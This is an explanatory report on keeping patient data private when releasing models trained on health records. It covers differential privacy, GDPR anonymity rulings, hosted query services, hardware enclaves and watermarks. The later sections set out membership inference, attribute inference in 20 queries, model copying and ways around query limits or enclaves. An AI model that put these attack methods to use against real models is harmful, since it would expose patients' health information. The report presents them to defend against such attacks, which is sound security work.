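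The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. An attacker examines the released model and decides whether to flag a particular patient. Let S be the set of all models that would lead the attacker to flag her. If her record was in the training data, the probability that the released model falls in S is the attack's true positive rate, TPR. If it was not, that probability is the false positive rate, FPR. The definition then gives

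TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The definition applies whatever method the attacker uses, because it covers every possible set S. It also applies regardless of what the attacker already knows. DARE UK explains the idea with an attacker who knows the entire data set except which of two people's records the researchers used.

If the false positive rate is 0.001 and δ is small enough to ignore, the limits are:

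| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | about 0.27% |
| 3 | 20.1 | about 2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | no useful limit, as the formula gives 298% |

The attack that identified 1.1% of training patients in the earlier example would be impossible at ε = 1 but not at ε = 3. The inequality holds for any ε, though it soon becomes too loose to be useful as ε rises. DARE UK is therefore wrong to state that theoretical limits exist only for ε below 1. Its sample rules for support vector machines set ε at 10 or more, where the inequality rules out almost no attacks. A researcher who describes a model as differentially private without giving ε has said very little about its safety.

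The strength of the protection also depends on whether it applies to each row or each patient. Software may treat each row as a separate person, so a patient with eight admissions counts as eight people. Preen and Smith point out that ε increases in proportion to the size of a group, and the same applies to one patient's rows. An ε of 1 for each admission could therefore mean an ε of 8 for the patient.

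### What preserves the guarantee and what breaks it

As long as the recipient has no further access to the training data, the limit holds even if they fine-tune the weights on new data, compress them, compare them with newspaper stories or attack them with software that nobody has yet written. Suppose a hospital alters the model and an attacker flags a patient after seeing the altered version. The possible original models that would have led to that flag form a set S, and the definition already covers every such set.

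Releasing a second model trained on the same records weakens the protection because the values of ε add up. Two models with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of up to 2, so an operator that approves several models from one data set needs to keep a running total of ε.

Researchers can also break the guarantee before release. DARE UK gives the example of a team that trains an ordinary model, then trains fifty differentially private versions and releases the one closest to the ordinary model. The guarantee applies to a version chosen at random, but this team chose by comparing each version with a model trained on the same patients' records without privacy noise, so one patient's record could affect the choice. The released model is no longer differentially private, even though each of the fifty was.

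The remedy is for the operator's staff to choose the random seed, the number that determines the noise, without knowing how well the resulting model performs. This is inconvenient because machine learning researchers normally train many versions and keep the best.

### The cost in accuracy

The noise that protects patients also makes a model less accurate, especially when the dataset is small. For example, to publish a count of deaths with ε = 1, an operator could add random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 patients. This makes no practical difference among 10,000 patients, but in a subgroup of 20 it amounts to 7 percentage points in the death rate. A neural network can lose much more accuracy than a count does, because training adds noise to many weights over many steps.

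DARE UK concludes that the noise needed for acceptable privacy typically reduces accuracy too much, which is a particular concern in medicine. Adding noise to a cancer model may protect the patients whose data trained it, but the lost accuracy may harm the patients it is used on. DARE UK wants staff and researchers to agree on how much accuracy each project can lose, but concedes that this may be unrealistic at the planning stage, before anyone has trained the model. Its advice is not entirely consistent, since it also tells developers of tools like SafeModel to use differentially private training wherever a version exists.

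The main alternative to differential privacy is to use ordinary methods for preventing overfitting, including penalising extreme weights and switching off random parts of a neural network during training. DARE UK cites research in which such methods balanced accuracy and privacy better than differential privacy did, but they do not provide a limit on privacy loss that holds against every attack.

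Operators routinely publish tables after suppressing counts below five, which does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. There is still a reason to require differential privacy for models. Staff can read every number in a table, but users can put an unlimited number of questions to a public model, including questions about people the staff never thought to check.

### Why attack tests go out of date

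A failed attack shows only that this attack did not work. The worst-case test leaves some margin for future improvements in attacks, because the simulated attacker has the real training records. But it uses the model's confidence in one particular way, and a better method might extract more from the same answers. Anyone with a copy of a public model can keep attacking it for decades after the operator's single test.

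A differential privacy guarantee does not weaken as attacks improve, but it depends on correct software and a low enough ε. An attack test can help with both. If an attack on a model with a claimed ε of 1 clearly succeeds more than that ε allows, there was a mistake in the training. If ε is 8, the guarantee offers so little protection that the attack results become the main evidence of safety. DARE UK therefore recommends attacking differentially private models too.

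DARE UK advises operators to keep the data and software that produced each released model so that they can investigate later problems. Staff could also use these to test an old model against a new attack, though if the model were public, they would find any weakness too late.

### Using the results to decide on release

*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework of 28 recommendations covering a project from design to model release, and assigns each one to a responsible role. The framework sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how severe the resulting leak of sensitive data could be.

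The two scales measure how likely an attack is and how severe its consequences would be. A public model that predicts hospital waiting times may attract attackers, but learning that someone was in its training data might reveal only that they once went to hospital. An attack is less likely on a model trained on people with HIV if only one hospital holds the model, but it could reveal a diagnosis. Researchers can reduce the likelihood of an attack by choosing a more restricted release. The severity depends mostly on whose data they used and what the model retains.

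The type of model determines which checks are worth running. *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), a poster on the same framework, groups models by what they produce. If a model stores training records, staff know it is unsafe without simulating an attack. The researchers can anonymise the data before training, or the operator can let trusted users query the model without receiving the file. For many other models, only simulated attacks can show the risk.

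Combining the likelihood and severity of a leak with the test results would give an operator a workable set of rules:

| Result of the checks | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| The file contains patients' records | Keep the file inside and allow restricted queries at most, or require a different model |
| An attack identifies some patients | Retrain with safer settings, or release only where someone controls who can query the model |
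| All attacks fail, but there is no useful mathematical limit | Publish only if a leak would do little harm; otherwise choose a release that the data controller can reverse |
| All attacks fail and ε is low for each patient | Consider public release |

Under these rules, a model of a sensitive disease might still be released only to another secure data environment, even if it withstood every attack. The approval should record which attacks staff ran, the software version, the true positive rates and any value of ε. Whoever holds the model later would then know which new attacks it has not been tested against.

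## When a released model is still personal data

Data protection law applies only to personal data, which the EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both define as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If someone could realistically use a released model to learn about the people in its training data, the model may be personal data. An organisation that holds it then needs a legal ground for using it, must keep it secure and must respect the rights of the people concerned. If the model is anonymous, none of these duties apply to it after release, and the data controller can rely only on what the recipient has agreed to by contract.

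A hospital that enters a new patient's details into a model is processing that patient's personal data and must comply with data protection law, even if the model itself is anonymous. This section is about whether a released model is still personal data relating to the people whose records trained it.

### The Green Paper's three categories

DARE UK sorts trained models by how likely they are to contain personal data:

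- **Anonymous.** The model resembles an ordinary table of averages, or the operator has robustly applied disclosure controls to it. Data protection law may not apply.
- **Possibly containing pseudonymised data.** In pseudonymised data, codes replace names, but someone with additional information could still link a record to a person. The model needs security measures that reflect the risk of a breach.
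- **Carrying a higher risk.** Someone may have deliberately hidden data in the model, or parts of it may be vulnerable to attack.

Unless a model is anonymous, DARE UK advises the data controller to consider a contract that settles who is responsible for it after release.

The three categories help an operator decide how closely to inspect a model, but in law a model either is or is not personal data for a given holder. A model with hidden patient records is personal data for anyone who could recover the records and identify the patients, just like a support vector machine that stores them by design. If a model falls in the middle "possibly" category, someone has to determine whether it is personal data before anyone can tell which duties apply.

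DARE UK also considers the answers from a model with query controls to be anonymous, and therefore outside data protection law. This claim is too strong, because membership inference can work from answers alone. DARE UK acknowledges that it did not investigate query controls in detail and advises caution in applying its recommendations on them.

### What must be unlikely, and for whom

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection regulators. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked it whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such models are not always anonymous and that regulators must judge each one separately.

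Some models cannot be anonymous because their purpose is to provide information about people in the training data. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice in order to imitate it. For any other model to be anonymous, the likelihood of two events must be insignificant:

1. Someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model.
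2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average across data subjects is not enough. The earlier model that exposed ten patients out of 1,000 would fail the EDPB's test if a realistic attacker could identify those ten.

The assessment covers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or another person. Regulators consider what additional information an attacker might have, what it would cost to get more, and which techniques exist or are in development. They must also consider people who were not meant to have the model.

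Unlike the operators' worst-case attack, this legal test covers only realistic attackers, so a model might fail the worst-case attack and still be legally anonymous. Passing is useful evidence of anonymity, but the EDPB warns that it does not prove it.

The EDPB distinguishes between a public model, which unknown people can attack by unknown methods, and an internal model that only employees can use. Regulators may accept different levels of testing for the two. However, they should also consider direct access to the model, so a developer cannot establish anonymity merely by limiting users to a query page.

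### The evidence a developer must keep

The developer has to demonstrate anonymity. The EDPB says that a regulator should ideally find the following in its records:

- any data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for deciding that none was necessary, and any advice from the data protection officer;
- the measures taken during design to make identification less likely, and the attacks they were meant to prevent;
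- the measures taken later in the model's life to remove personal data or confirm their absence;
- evidence of resistance to attack, including the ratio of training data to parameters, who tested the model, when and how, and the results;
- the information given to users of the model about remaining risks.

If the developer's documentation does not allow a regulator to confirm that the developer took effective measures, the regulator may find a breach of the legal duty of accountability, even if nobody has extracted any data from the model.

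A recipient also has reason to ask for these records. The EDPB expects an organisation deploying another developer's model that still contains personal data to have checked that the developer did not process the data unlawfully. If the developer has made the model anonymous, any earlier unlawful processing should not affect its later use. The developer and the recipient therefore both benefit from a finding of anonymity, which is a reason for an independent operator to examine the evidence.

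The EDPB's opinion leaves an important gap for health research because it does not analyse the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data, which include health and genetic information. Its test can help to decide whether a model trained on hospital records is anonymous, but the opinion does not explain what those rules require if the model is not anonymous.

### How CNIL treats open and restricted models

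The French regulator, CNIL, turned the EDPB's test into practical steps. It first published its guidance on 22 July 2025, as Bouguettaya reports in *France*. The English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), tells developers to look first for signs that a model may have memorised personal data. These include rare or duplicated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, overfitting, and training without differential privacy. Developers still cannot assume that a model is safe if these signs are absent.

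One of CNIL's examples is a model that predicts the risk of lung cancer from air pollution, using patients' locations, medical histories and habits. Few patients come from certain areas, so their records stand out. An attacker might use the model's scores to learn whether one of these patients has lung cancer. CNIL considers the rare records enough on their own to require attack tests.

Developers should start with easy attacks and move on to harder ones. For example, a hospital fine-tunes a language model, originally trained on public text, on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries to the model extract personal data that came from the public text. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical reports are equally exposed, or it can try harder attacks to find out. The model is not anonymous in either case, but further testing may affect how strictly the hospital has to protect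 it.

Like the EDPB, CNIL accepts that restricted access can reduce the likelihood of identification without making it insignificant. Contract terms can supplement technical protection but cannot replace it, so a hospital's promise not to attack a leaky model cannot by itself make the model anonymous.

Under CNIL's guidance, a developer can also host a model that is personal data inside a system that returns only limited answers. Using the system may then fall outside the GDPR, even though the model itself does not. Users must have no realistic way to reach or reconstruct the model, and the developer must always test the system against attacks. CNIL recommends sharing enough documentation for users to verify that their use falls outside the GDPR. This approach is much stricter than DARE UK's, which generally assumes that the answers are anonymous.

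A finding that a model is anonymous can also stop being valid as attacks improve, so CNIL tells developers to review it regularly. If a new attack succeeds, a developer who tested and documented the model properly may not be at fault, but the model can still come within the GDPR.

### The UK Information Commissioner's approach

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published its current guidance on anonymisation in March 2025. The guidance treats identifiability as a spectrum, and the test is whether the risk of identification is sufficiently remote. An organisation can judge this by imagining a "motivated intruder" who is reasonably competent but has no prior knowledge of the data, and who searches public sources and questions people who might know more.

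An organisation that releases information openly has to consider what anyone in the world might do with it. If the release is restricted, the organisation can take account of who the recipients are, what else they know and what safeguards protect the data. The same information can therefore be anonymous in a controlled setting and personal data once published.

The motivated intruder test suits published tables better than model weights, because anyone can look for an unusual patient in a table, but membership inference requires some skill in machine learning. Free attack software reduces the skill needed, and an operator would be unwise to assume that an intruder could not use it.

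In its separate guidance on AI, the ICO accepts that some models contain personal data by design and others inadvertently. An organisation that buys a model storing patients' records has those records as soon as it receives the file, and doesn't need to attack the model to extract them.

### The same data in different hands

In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the Court of Justice of the EU considered whether a website operator could identify visitors with help from their internet providers. According to the law firm White & Case (2026), the case led to a broad rule that pseudonymised information was personal data if the controller could access the additional information needed to identify someone. Firms therefore had to treat a lot of information as personal data.

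The Court returned to the question in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing EU banks, had invited comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told people Deloitte would receive their comments.

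The Court held that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person", as a commentary in the National Law Review emphasises. It depends on whether the holder has means reasonably likely to identify someone. The comments could be personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte. However, the SRB's duty to inform people of the recipients of their data depended on its own position when it collected the data, so it could not escape that duty by showing that Deloitte was unable to identify anyone.

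The ruling does not bind UK courts, but they may take it into account. The ICO already accepts that the same information can be personal data for one holder but not for another.

The case concerned written comments, so applying it to models is an inference. Suppose researchers train a model on the coded records of Welsh heart patients, and an attacker who already knows a patient's age, medication and hospital visits can tell with fair confidence whether that patient was in the training data. The original controller has the records and can link the codes to names, so it should treat the model as personal data throughout.

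**Public release.** The publisher should treat the model as personal data, because the people who download it will probably include someone who knows one of the patients well enough to carry out the attack. A student who downloads the model but has no information about any of the patients might still argue that it is not personal data in her hands.

**Transfer between environments.** The usual restrictions of a secure data environment leave researchers in Scotland few ways to identify anyone. If they have no data about the Welsh patients, the model may not be personal data for them. It could be personal data if the environment also holds records of patients who moved from Wales to Scotland, particularly if its operator can link codes to names. The Welsh controller must still treat the transfer as a disclosure of personal data, just as the SRB had to account for what it sent to Deloitte.

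**Release to an outside party.** A software company with no patient records may be unable to identify anyone from the model, while a Welsh hospital that treated the same patients could do so easily. The model could therefore be personal data for the hospital but not for the company, even if the controller trusts the hospital more. If the company supplied the model to the hospital, it could no longer rely on its own inability to identify people, because the Court also considered whether later recipients could. If the hospital could only send queries, whether the model was personal data would depend on whether the answers revealed who was in the training data.

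### Attempts to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to make the GDPR's definition of personal data depend on who holds the information. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. For the software company in the example, this would have removed the difficulty over supplying the model to a hospital.

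The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they argued that the law should define what counts as personal data rather than what doesn't. They also opposed letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data cease to be personal. The National Law Review commentary defends the holder-by-holder approach as consistent with the Court's earlier decisions.

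National governments sought a narrower change. In an April 2026 draft, the Council of the EU, which represents them, moved the test of reasonably likely means from the GDPR's introductory recitals into its binding articles and asked the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. A September draft stated that pseudonymised data are not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual, as Tar (2026) reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*.

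EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data and added provisions on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not agreed its own position when White wrote on 22 October, and negotiations on a final text could not begin until it did. Until a new law passes, the current definition and *EDPS v SRB* continue to apply.

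The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also leaves the definition of personal data unchanged. A previous bill that would have narrowed it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The Act clarifies that scientific research can include commercial research. This may affect when a company can use patient data to train a model, but not whether the finished model is personal data.

### Does a model contain its training data?

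The EDPB considers that training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. The parameters may look nothing like the original records, but the test is whether someone can recover information from them. The law already takes this approach to other formats, such as a compressed photograph, which still shows a person although nobody can see a face in the file's ones and zeros. The argument is conclusive for a support vector machine that stores rows of patient data, and strong for a language model that reproduces passages from its training text.

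Hamburg's data protection regulator took the opposite view of large language models in 2024. It argued that their weights record statistical relationships between fragments of words, and that no individual weight refers to a person. On this view, storing a model does not count as processing personal data, though the model's outputs may contain some.

Ritchie and colleagues make a statistical version of the same argument. A useful model has to capture general patterns, so it makes errors about individuals. If it described everyone in the training data exactly, it would work badly on new patients. Operators already publish regression coefficients on similar reasoning, which raises the question of why a larger number of coefficients should have a different status.

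A model that describes most patients only in general terms may still contain personal data, because it can memorise a few unusual patients. The EDPB also recognises that extracted personal data may be inaccurate, since a wrong statement about an identifiable person is still about that person. A blurred reconstruction of a scan is therefore not automatically anonymous.

The case for treating a model as a source of inference, rather than as personal data, is strongest when it reveals no more about its training patients than about similar people outside the data. If a model shows that smoking raises the risk of cancer, anyone can infer that a politician who smokes is at higher risk, whether or not researchers used his record. If that made the model his personal data, almost any medical finding would be personal data about everyone it described. Operators who test for attribute inference can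 distinguish this general knowledge from a leak by comparing what the model reveals about training patients with what it reveals about outsiders.

The EDPB does not use that comparison as its legal test. It asks for evidence that a model's outputs do not "relate to" the people in the training data, but does not explain how to treat a prediction that would have been the same without their records. It also sets no numerical threshold for an insignificant likelihood, and neither it nor CNIL specifies a value of ε that would make a model anonymous.

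A decision tree may also contain many small groups in which every patient had the same outcome, which reveals the outcome of anyone known to belong to one. When a table contains a few such groups, output checkers can find them and judge them in context. Ritchie and colleagues regard it as unresolved whether any one group matters when a model has a great many. They also note that the operators of secure environments want to prevent anyone from even believing they have identified a patient, while computer scientists measure how often an attacker is right. The European test depends on how likely it is that someone could obtain personal data, so it is closer to the computer scientists' approach.

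The EDPB issued its opinion nine months before *EDPS v SRB*, and the two are not easy to reconcile. The opinion requires a developer to consider what the controller, other people and even unintended recipients could do, whereas the Court looked at what a particular holder could do. A second secure data environment could rely on the ruling to argue that a model is anonymous in its hands, but a regulator following the opinion might answer that someone could still steal the file.

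## Technical controls that keep working after release

The surest way to stop people from copying a model is to keep the file on a server, where users submit a patient's details and receive only a prediction. This kind of hosted service is the most secure form of what DARE UK calls model query control. But some recipients need the file itself, for instance to run the model on a scanner with no internet connection. The remaining controls then have to work on a computer that the recipient owns and can tamper with.

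Hosting also avoids the loss of accuracy that can come from building privacy into the model. Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues measured this loss on three models in *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI*. A differentially private support vector machine resisted attack much better than the ordinary version, but its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.60. A hosted model can keep its full accuracy because the service around it provides the protection. At their workshop, researchers ranked hosting highest of six techniques for preserving a model's usefulness, while data owners ranked it third for the confidence it gave them.

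### How a hosted service handles a query

Suppose a doctor in Glasgow wants to know a patient's risk of cancer, and the model runs in a secure data environment elsewhere in Scotland. A well-designed service would handle her request as follows:

1. The doctor signs in with a personal account, and the service confirms that the host has approved her. If a whole ward shared one login, nobody could trace a misused query to a person.
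2. The service checks that her computer's internet address belongs to an approved network. DARE UK gives the example of a model for NHS Scotland that rejects all traffic from elsewhere. This stops an outsider who has stolen her password, but not a colleague down the corridor.
3. The service rejects impossible values. A stricter version accepts only data linked to a real patient, so that nobody can ask about invented ones.
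4. It counts her recent queries and refuses the request if she has reached her limit.
5. A script converts the patient's details into the form the model expects, and the model calculates the risk. Hotchkiss and colleagues suggest standard software for this step, such as TensorFlow Serving, TorchServe or MLflow.
6. The service makes the answer less precise before sending it, for example by replacing 93.8% with "high risk".
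7. It records who asked, when and from where, what they entered and what answer they received. This log contains patients' details, so the host has to protect it too.
8. Monitoring software looks for suspicious patterns, such as many repetitive queries from one address, and alerts staff, who can suspend the account.

DARE UK recommends that an outside firm carry out penetration tests, in which specialists try to get round the controls. They might look for a way to skip the login, reset the query count or access the model's weights. These tests could miss leaks through permitted queries, so the operator's staff should also run membership and attribute inference attacks from an ordinary account on the service.

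A hosted service also connects the secure environment to the internet, from which it is normally isolated. The operator can reduce the risk by keeping the model and the research records on separate servers. An intruder who broke into the model's server might steal the model, but would not find the records there.

Some hospitals may not want to send patients' details to another organisation. For these cases, Hotchkiss and colleagues suggest homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. The hospital encrypts the query, the host runs the model on it, and only the hospital can decrypt the answer. However, the host can no longer check the inputs or notice that 20 queries are almost identical, which makes it harder to protect the people in the training data.

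### Who hosts the model and who pays

DARE UK lists the operator, a trusted third party and the researchers' own institution as possible hosts. If the operator hosts the model, the file never leaves the operator's control. Any other host must first receive the file, and query controls don't stop that host from inspecting the weights. A committee that approves a university as host therefore approves releasing the model to that university, as well as a service for doctors.

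The host also has to keep the service running. If a hospital relies on a model for urgent decisions, an outage could delay treatment. A research group may struggle to maintain a clinical service after its grant ends. DARE UK notes that when an operator hosts researchers' models, the researchers may want a guarantee that the models will stay available.

DARE UK expects researchers to cover the cost of hosting, whoever hosts the model. The cost includes designing the service, enforcing the limits and defending against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it stops responding. DARE UK gives no estimate and leaves the economics of supporting AI in secure environments to future research. Hotchkiss and colleagues expect hosting to save much of the staff time spent evaluating models for release. The saving will be smaller if staff also test the hosted model by attacking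 it, as the example in the next part suggests they should.

The most developed British work on hosting comes from Swansea University and Dementias Platform UK, which gives researchers access to data to study dementia. Dementias Platform UK's *Safeguarding Patient Privacy in AI Development* recommends secure hosting for models that are ready for real-world use. In 2025 Hotchkiss and colleagues reported developing a hosting system as part of their framework for AI research. Neither that report nor their earlier recommendations name a hosted model, its users or its running costs. The work is evidence that an operator can build such a service, but it does not yet show that doctors can depend on one.

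Hotchkiss and colleagues also propose a library of models inside each secure environment. A researcher who wanted to reproduce a published result would apply to use the model there, just as they would for the data. This might satisfy some funders and journals that ask researchers to share their models, without a public release.

### What an attacker can learn from 20 queries

DARE UK considers the answers from a query-controlled model to be anonymous. This view assumes that an attacker needs to see how the model responds to a wide range of inputs, which query limits prevent. But an attacker interested in one person needs only the answers about that person.

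In DARE UK's example of attribute inference, an attacker who already knew four facts about a politician needed only 20 queries to infer the other two, weight category and blood pressure. Each query tested one combination of the two.

A doctor with a busy clinic might need 50 queries a day. A daily limit of 50 would let the attacker finish in a morning. A limit of five would make the service useless to the doctor and still delay the attack by only a few days. Hotchkiss and colleagues state in one place that query restrictions prevent attacks and in another that they reduce them, but this example supports only the second claim.

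A rate limit does restrict how many people an attacker can target. At 50 queries a day, one account could make 18,250 queries a year, enough to run this attack on 912 people. The limit therefore helps protect a database of a million patients, but not a specific person the attacker has chosen in advance, such as a politician.

Less precise answers might help, depending on how the host simplifies them. The five highest scores in the example are 93.8%, 57.7%, 54.4%, 54.2% and 54.2%. Rounding to the nearest ten turns them into 90%, 60%, 50%, 50% and 50%, so the politician's combination still stands out. If the host reported only whether a score was above 50%, at least five combinations would look the same. But if it flagged only scores above 90%, it would flag only the politician's combination, and the attack would work as well as before.

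Membership inference can take even fewer queries. DARE UK's insolvency model gives scores near 75% or 25% to people who took part in the study and near 50% to everyone else. An employment agency that has discovered this pattern needs only one query per job applicant to infer whether they took part. Rounding the scores to the nearest ten would not hide the pattern. Returning only "likely" or "unlikely" would defeat this simple test, though more elaborate attacks can work on such answers.

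The attribute attack might be detectable from the log, because its 20 queries share four facts and differ in only two. However, a doctor checking how weight loss would change a patient's risk might produce a similar pattern. An attacker could also spread the queries over several weeks or divide them among colleagues, and DARE UK acknowledges that users might collude. Even a correct alert may come after the attacker has the answer.

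The most effective control against this attack is to accept only real patients' data. If the service takes its inputs directly from the hospital's records, an attacker cannot submit 20 versions of the politician's details. The attacker would need access to his record to make even one query, and the record would already show his weight and blood pressure. This works for a hospital whose record system can connect to the service, but it would not suit a public website where people type in their own details, or researchers who want to test the model on invented cases.

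A host that limits queries therefore cannot assume that the model's answers are anonymous. DARE UK suggests that offering a model as a web service may remove the need for attack tests, except with highly sensitive data, but its example is a reason to run them on any hosted model trained on health records. If the attacks fail through the service's own interface, the host has some evidence that the answers are anonymous. If they succeed, the host needs to change the model or the inputs the service accepts.

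### What it takes to copy a whole model

Query limits are more useful against someone who wants to copy the model. An attacker with a copy would be able to make unlimited queries without logging in or having their activity recorded, so preventing copying protects all the other controls.

The number of queries required depends on how complicated the model is. A logistic regression calculates a probability p from inputs x₁ to x_d using the formula

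log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

The attacker chooses the inputs and sees p, so each answer gives one equation in the unknowns b and the d weights. If the service returns exact probabilities, d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all of them.

If the politician's cancer model were a regression of this kind, age, smoking, diabetes and asthma would take one input each. The four weight categories would need three yes-or-no inputs, because a patient in none of the first three must be in the fourth, and the five blood pressure categories would need four for the same reason. That makes 11 inputs and 12 unknowns, so an attacker could copy the entire model in 12 queries, fewer than the 20 needed to attack one politician. The privacy risk would usually be small, since operators already publish regression coefficients, but a developer could not count on keeping the model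 secret.

A neural network with a million weights is much harder to copy. If each answer supplies one number, an exact copy needs roughly a million queries, which would take one account about 55 years at 50 queries a day. A thousand accounts would need only 20 days, so the host should limit queries by organisation as well as by user. An attacker may also settle for an imitation that gives the same answers as the original most of the time, which can take far fewer queries.

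Detailed outputs make a model easier to copy. Some language models can return log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites research that used log-probabilities to uncover details of a model's size and internal structure. A host should return no more detail than the user's task requires.

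### Controls on a computer the recipient owns

If the recipient has the model file, the controller can try to make the recipient's own computer enforce the limits. Each of the following methods stops some misuse, but the recipient can change the computer's software, read its memory and open its case.

**Licence checks** in a program confirm that the user has permission before the model runs. The program might contact the supplier's server or look for a valid licence on the computer, and it can also count queries. These checks stop staff from exceeding a query limit by mistake or installing the model in an unapproved department. They rely on the recipient leaving the program alone, because a skilled programmer can remove the check or extract the model and run it elsewhere.

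**Encrypted weights** are unreadable without a key. Encryption protects the model if someone intercepts the file or steals a hospital laptop that does not also hold the key. But the computer normally has to decrypt the weights to make a prediction, and an administrator can then copy them from its memory. DARE UK considered hiding only the riskiest parts of a model, such as the patient records in a support vector machine, and rejected the idea as impractical. It left whole-model encryption and key management to future research.

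Homomorphic encryption could in principle keep the weights encrypted during the calculation. Hotchkiss and colleagues report that it is often very slow and can perform only some calculations efficiently. The predictions would also be encrypted, and a hospital with the key to read them could decrypt the weights too. The operator would therefore have to keep the key and decrypt every prediction, and it would probably be simpler for the operator to host the model.

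**Hardware enclaves** are sealed areas of a processor that keep a program and its data separate from the rest of the computer, including its administrator. Remote attestation lets the operator check, from a distance, which program is running inside. To release a model to a hospital in this way:

1. The operator encrypts the weights, sends the file to the hospital and keeps the key.
2. The hospital's computer starts an enclave and loads the program that will run the model. The processor calculates a short code, called a measurement, that would change if anyone altered the program.
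3. The operator sends a random number. The processor signs the number and the measurement with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The operator checks the signature, and confirms that the measurement matches the approved program. The random number shows that the reply is new and not a recording.
5. The operator sends the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can read.
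6. The enclave decrypts the weights and answers queries within the limits written into the program.

Attestation gives much stronger protection than an ordinary licence check, because an altered program produces a different measurement and never receives the key. The operator has to trust the manufacturer's design and the secrecy of the signing keys. The operator also has to trust the approved program, because attestation confirms which program is running but not whether it has bugs.

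A recipient who owns the hardware can still attack the enclave, perhaps by connecting equipment to the computer's memory, or by inferring secrets from its power use or the timing of its calculations. Someone who extracted a signing key could imitate a genuine enclave and ask the operator for the weights. A simpler attack is to restore an old saved state of the program, which may reset its query counter, so the operator should keep the count on its own server. Enclaves also don't prevent leaks through permitted answers, so the politician's 20 queries would work just as well.

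Running models in enclaves is possible but not yet routine. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, sets out design principles and security risks for such systems. Charnock and colleagues observe that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools in general need to become more efficient and less burdensome. The UK government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, describes protecting model weights without losing performance or availability as a new technical challenge. The government has set up a joint research programme on this challenge with the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre.

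**Expiring keys** make the recipient return to the operator for permission at regular intervals. If each key lasts 24 hours, the operator can enforce a recall within a day by refusing to issue the next one. A 30-day key would require less frequent contact but might leave an unsafe model running for a month.

The term "key expiry" is slightly misleading, because a key that decrypts a file today will still decrypt it in ten years. Expiry works only if the program deletes the key and the decrypted weights on time. On an ordinary computer, the owner can save a copy of either, or set the system clock back if the program relies on it. An enclave makes this harder, but it cannot help if the owner has already extracted the weights. A short expiry also creates a clinical risk, since a network failure at the operator could switch off a hospital's model. The operator might therefore allow a short grace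 period and warn the hospital before the key expires.

These methods suit a hospital that intends to follow the rules but might suffer a theft or employ a careless administrator. They work poorly for a recipient the controller does not trust, so if such a recipient needs predictions, the controller should offer a hosted service or refuse.

### Marks that identify a leaked copy

A watermark is a hidden pattern that someone adds to a model so that they can recognise the model later. It can help show where a leaked copy came from, but it does not stop anyone from copying or attacking the model.

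Secret test questions can help an operator identify stolen copies of a model. The operator invents 100 patients with combinations of details that no real patient would have, labels each one high or low risk by coin toss, and trains the model to give those labels. If a suspicious model later appears online, the operator asks it about the same 100 patients. An unrelated model would match about 50 of the labels by luck, and the chance of it matching 80 or more is less than one in a billion. The operator only needs to query the suspicious model, so the test works even if the thief offers it through a website and keeps the file hidden.

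Another method places a faint pattern in the model's weights. This avoids teaching the model strange answers, but the operator must obtain the suspected copy's weights to look for the pattern. The method also fails if the thief trained an imitation on the model's answers, because the imitation has new weights.

A fingerprint, in the usual sense, relies on features the model already has, so the model does not need to be changed. The operator records how the model answers a set of unusual cases and later looks for the same answers elsewhere. Identical copies have identical fingerprints, so a fingerprint cannot distinguish between recipients. Some writers also use "fingerprint" for a separate mark in each copy.

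Giving each copy its own mark is more useful for tracing a leak. Suppose an operator releases a model to 20 hospitals and gives each copy its own random answers to the 100 secret questions. A leaked copy should match one hospital's list almost perfectly and the other lists about half the time. The operator should deposit the lists with an independent body before release, so that nobody can accuse it of inventing them afterwards. A match shows whose copy leaked but not who was to blame, as a thief may have stolen it from a hospital that took every reasonable precaution. Two hospitals could also together weaken their marks by averaging the weights of their copies.

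Fine-tuning can weaken any of these marks, because nothing in the new data reinforces the secret answers. The evidence is still overwhelming if a model gives 80 of the 100 answers, but it is weak at 60, because about one unrelated model in 35 would match that many by chance. An operator that checked hundreds of models online would find several unrelated ones that reached 60.

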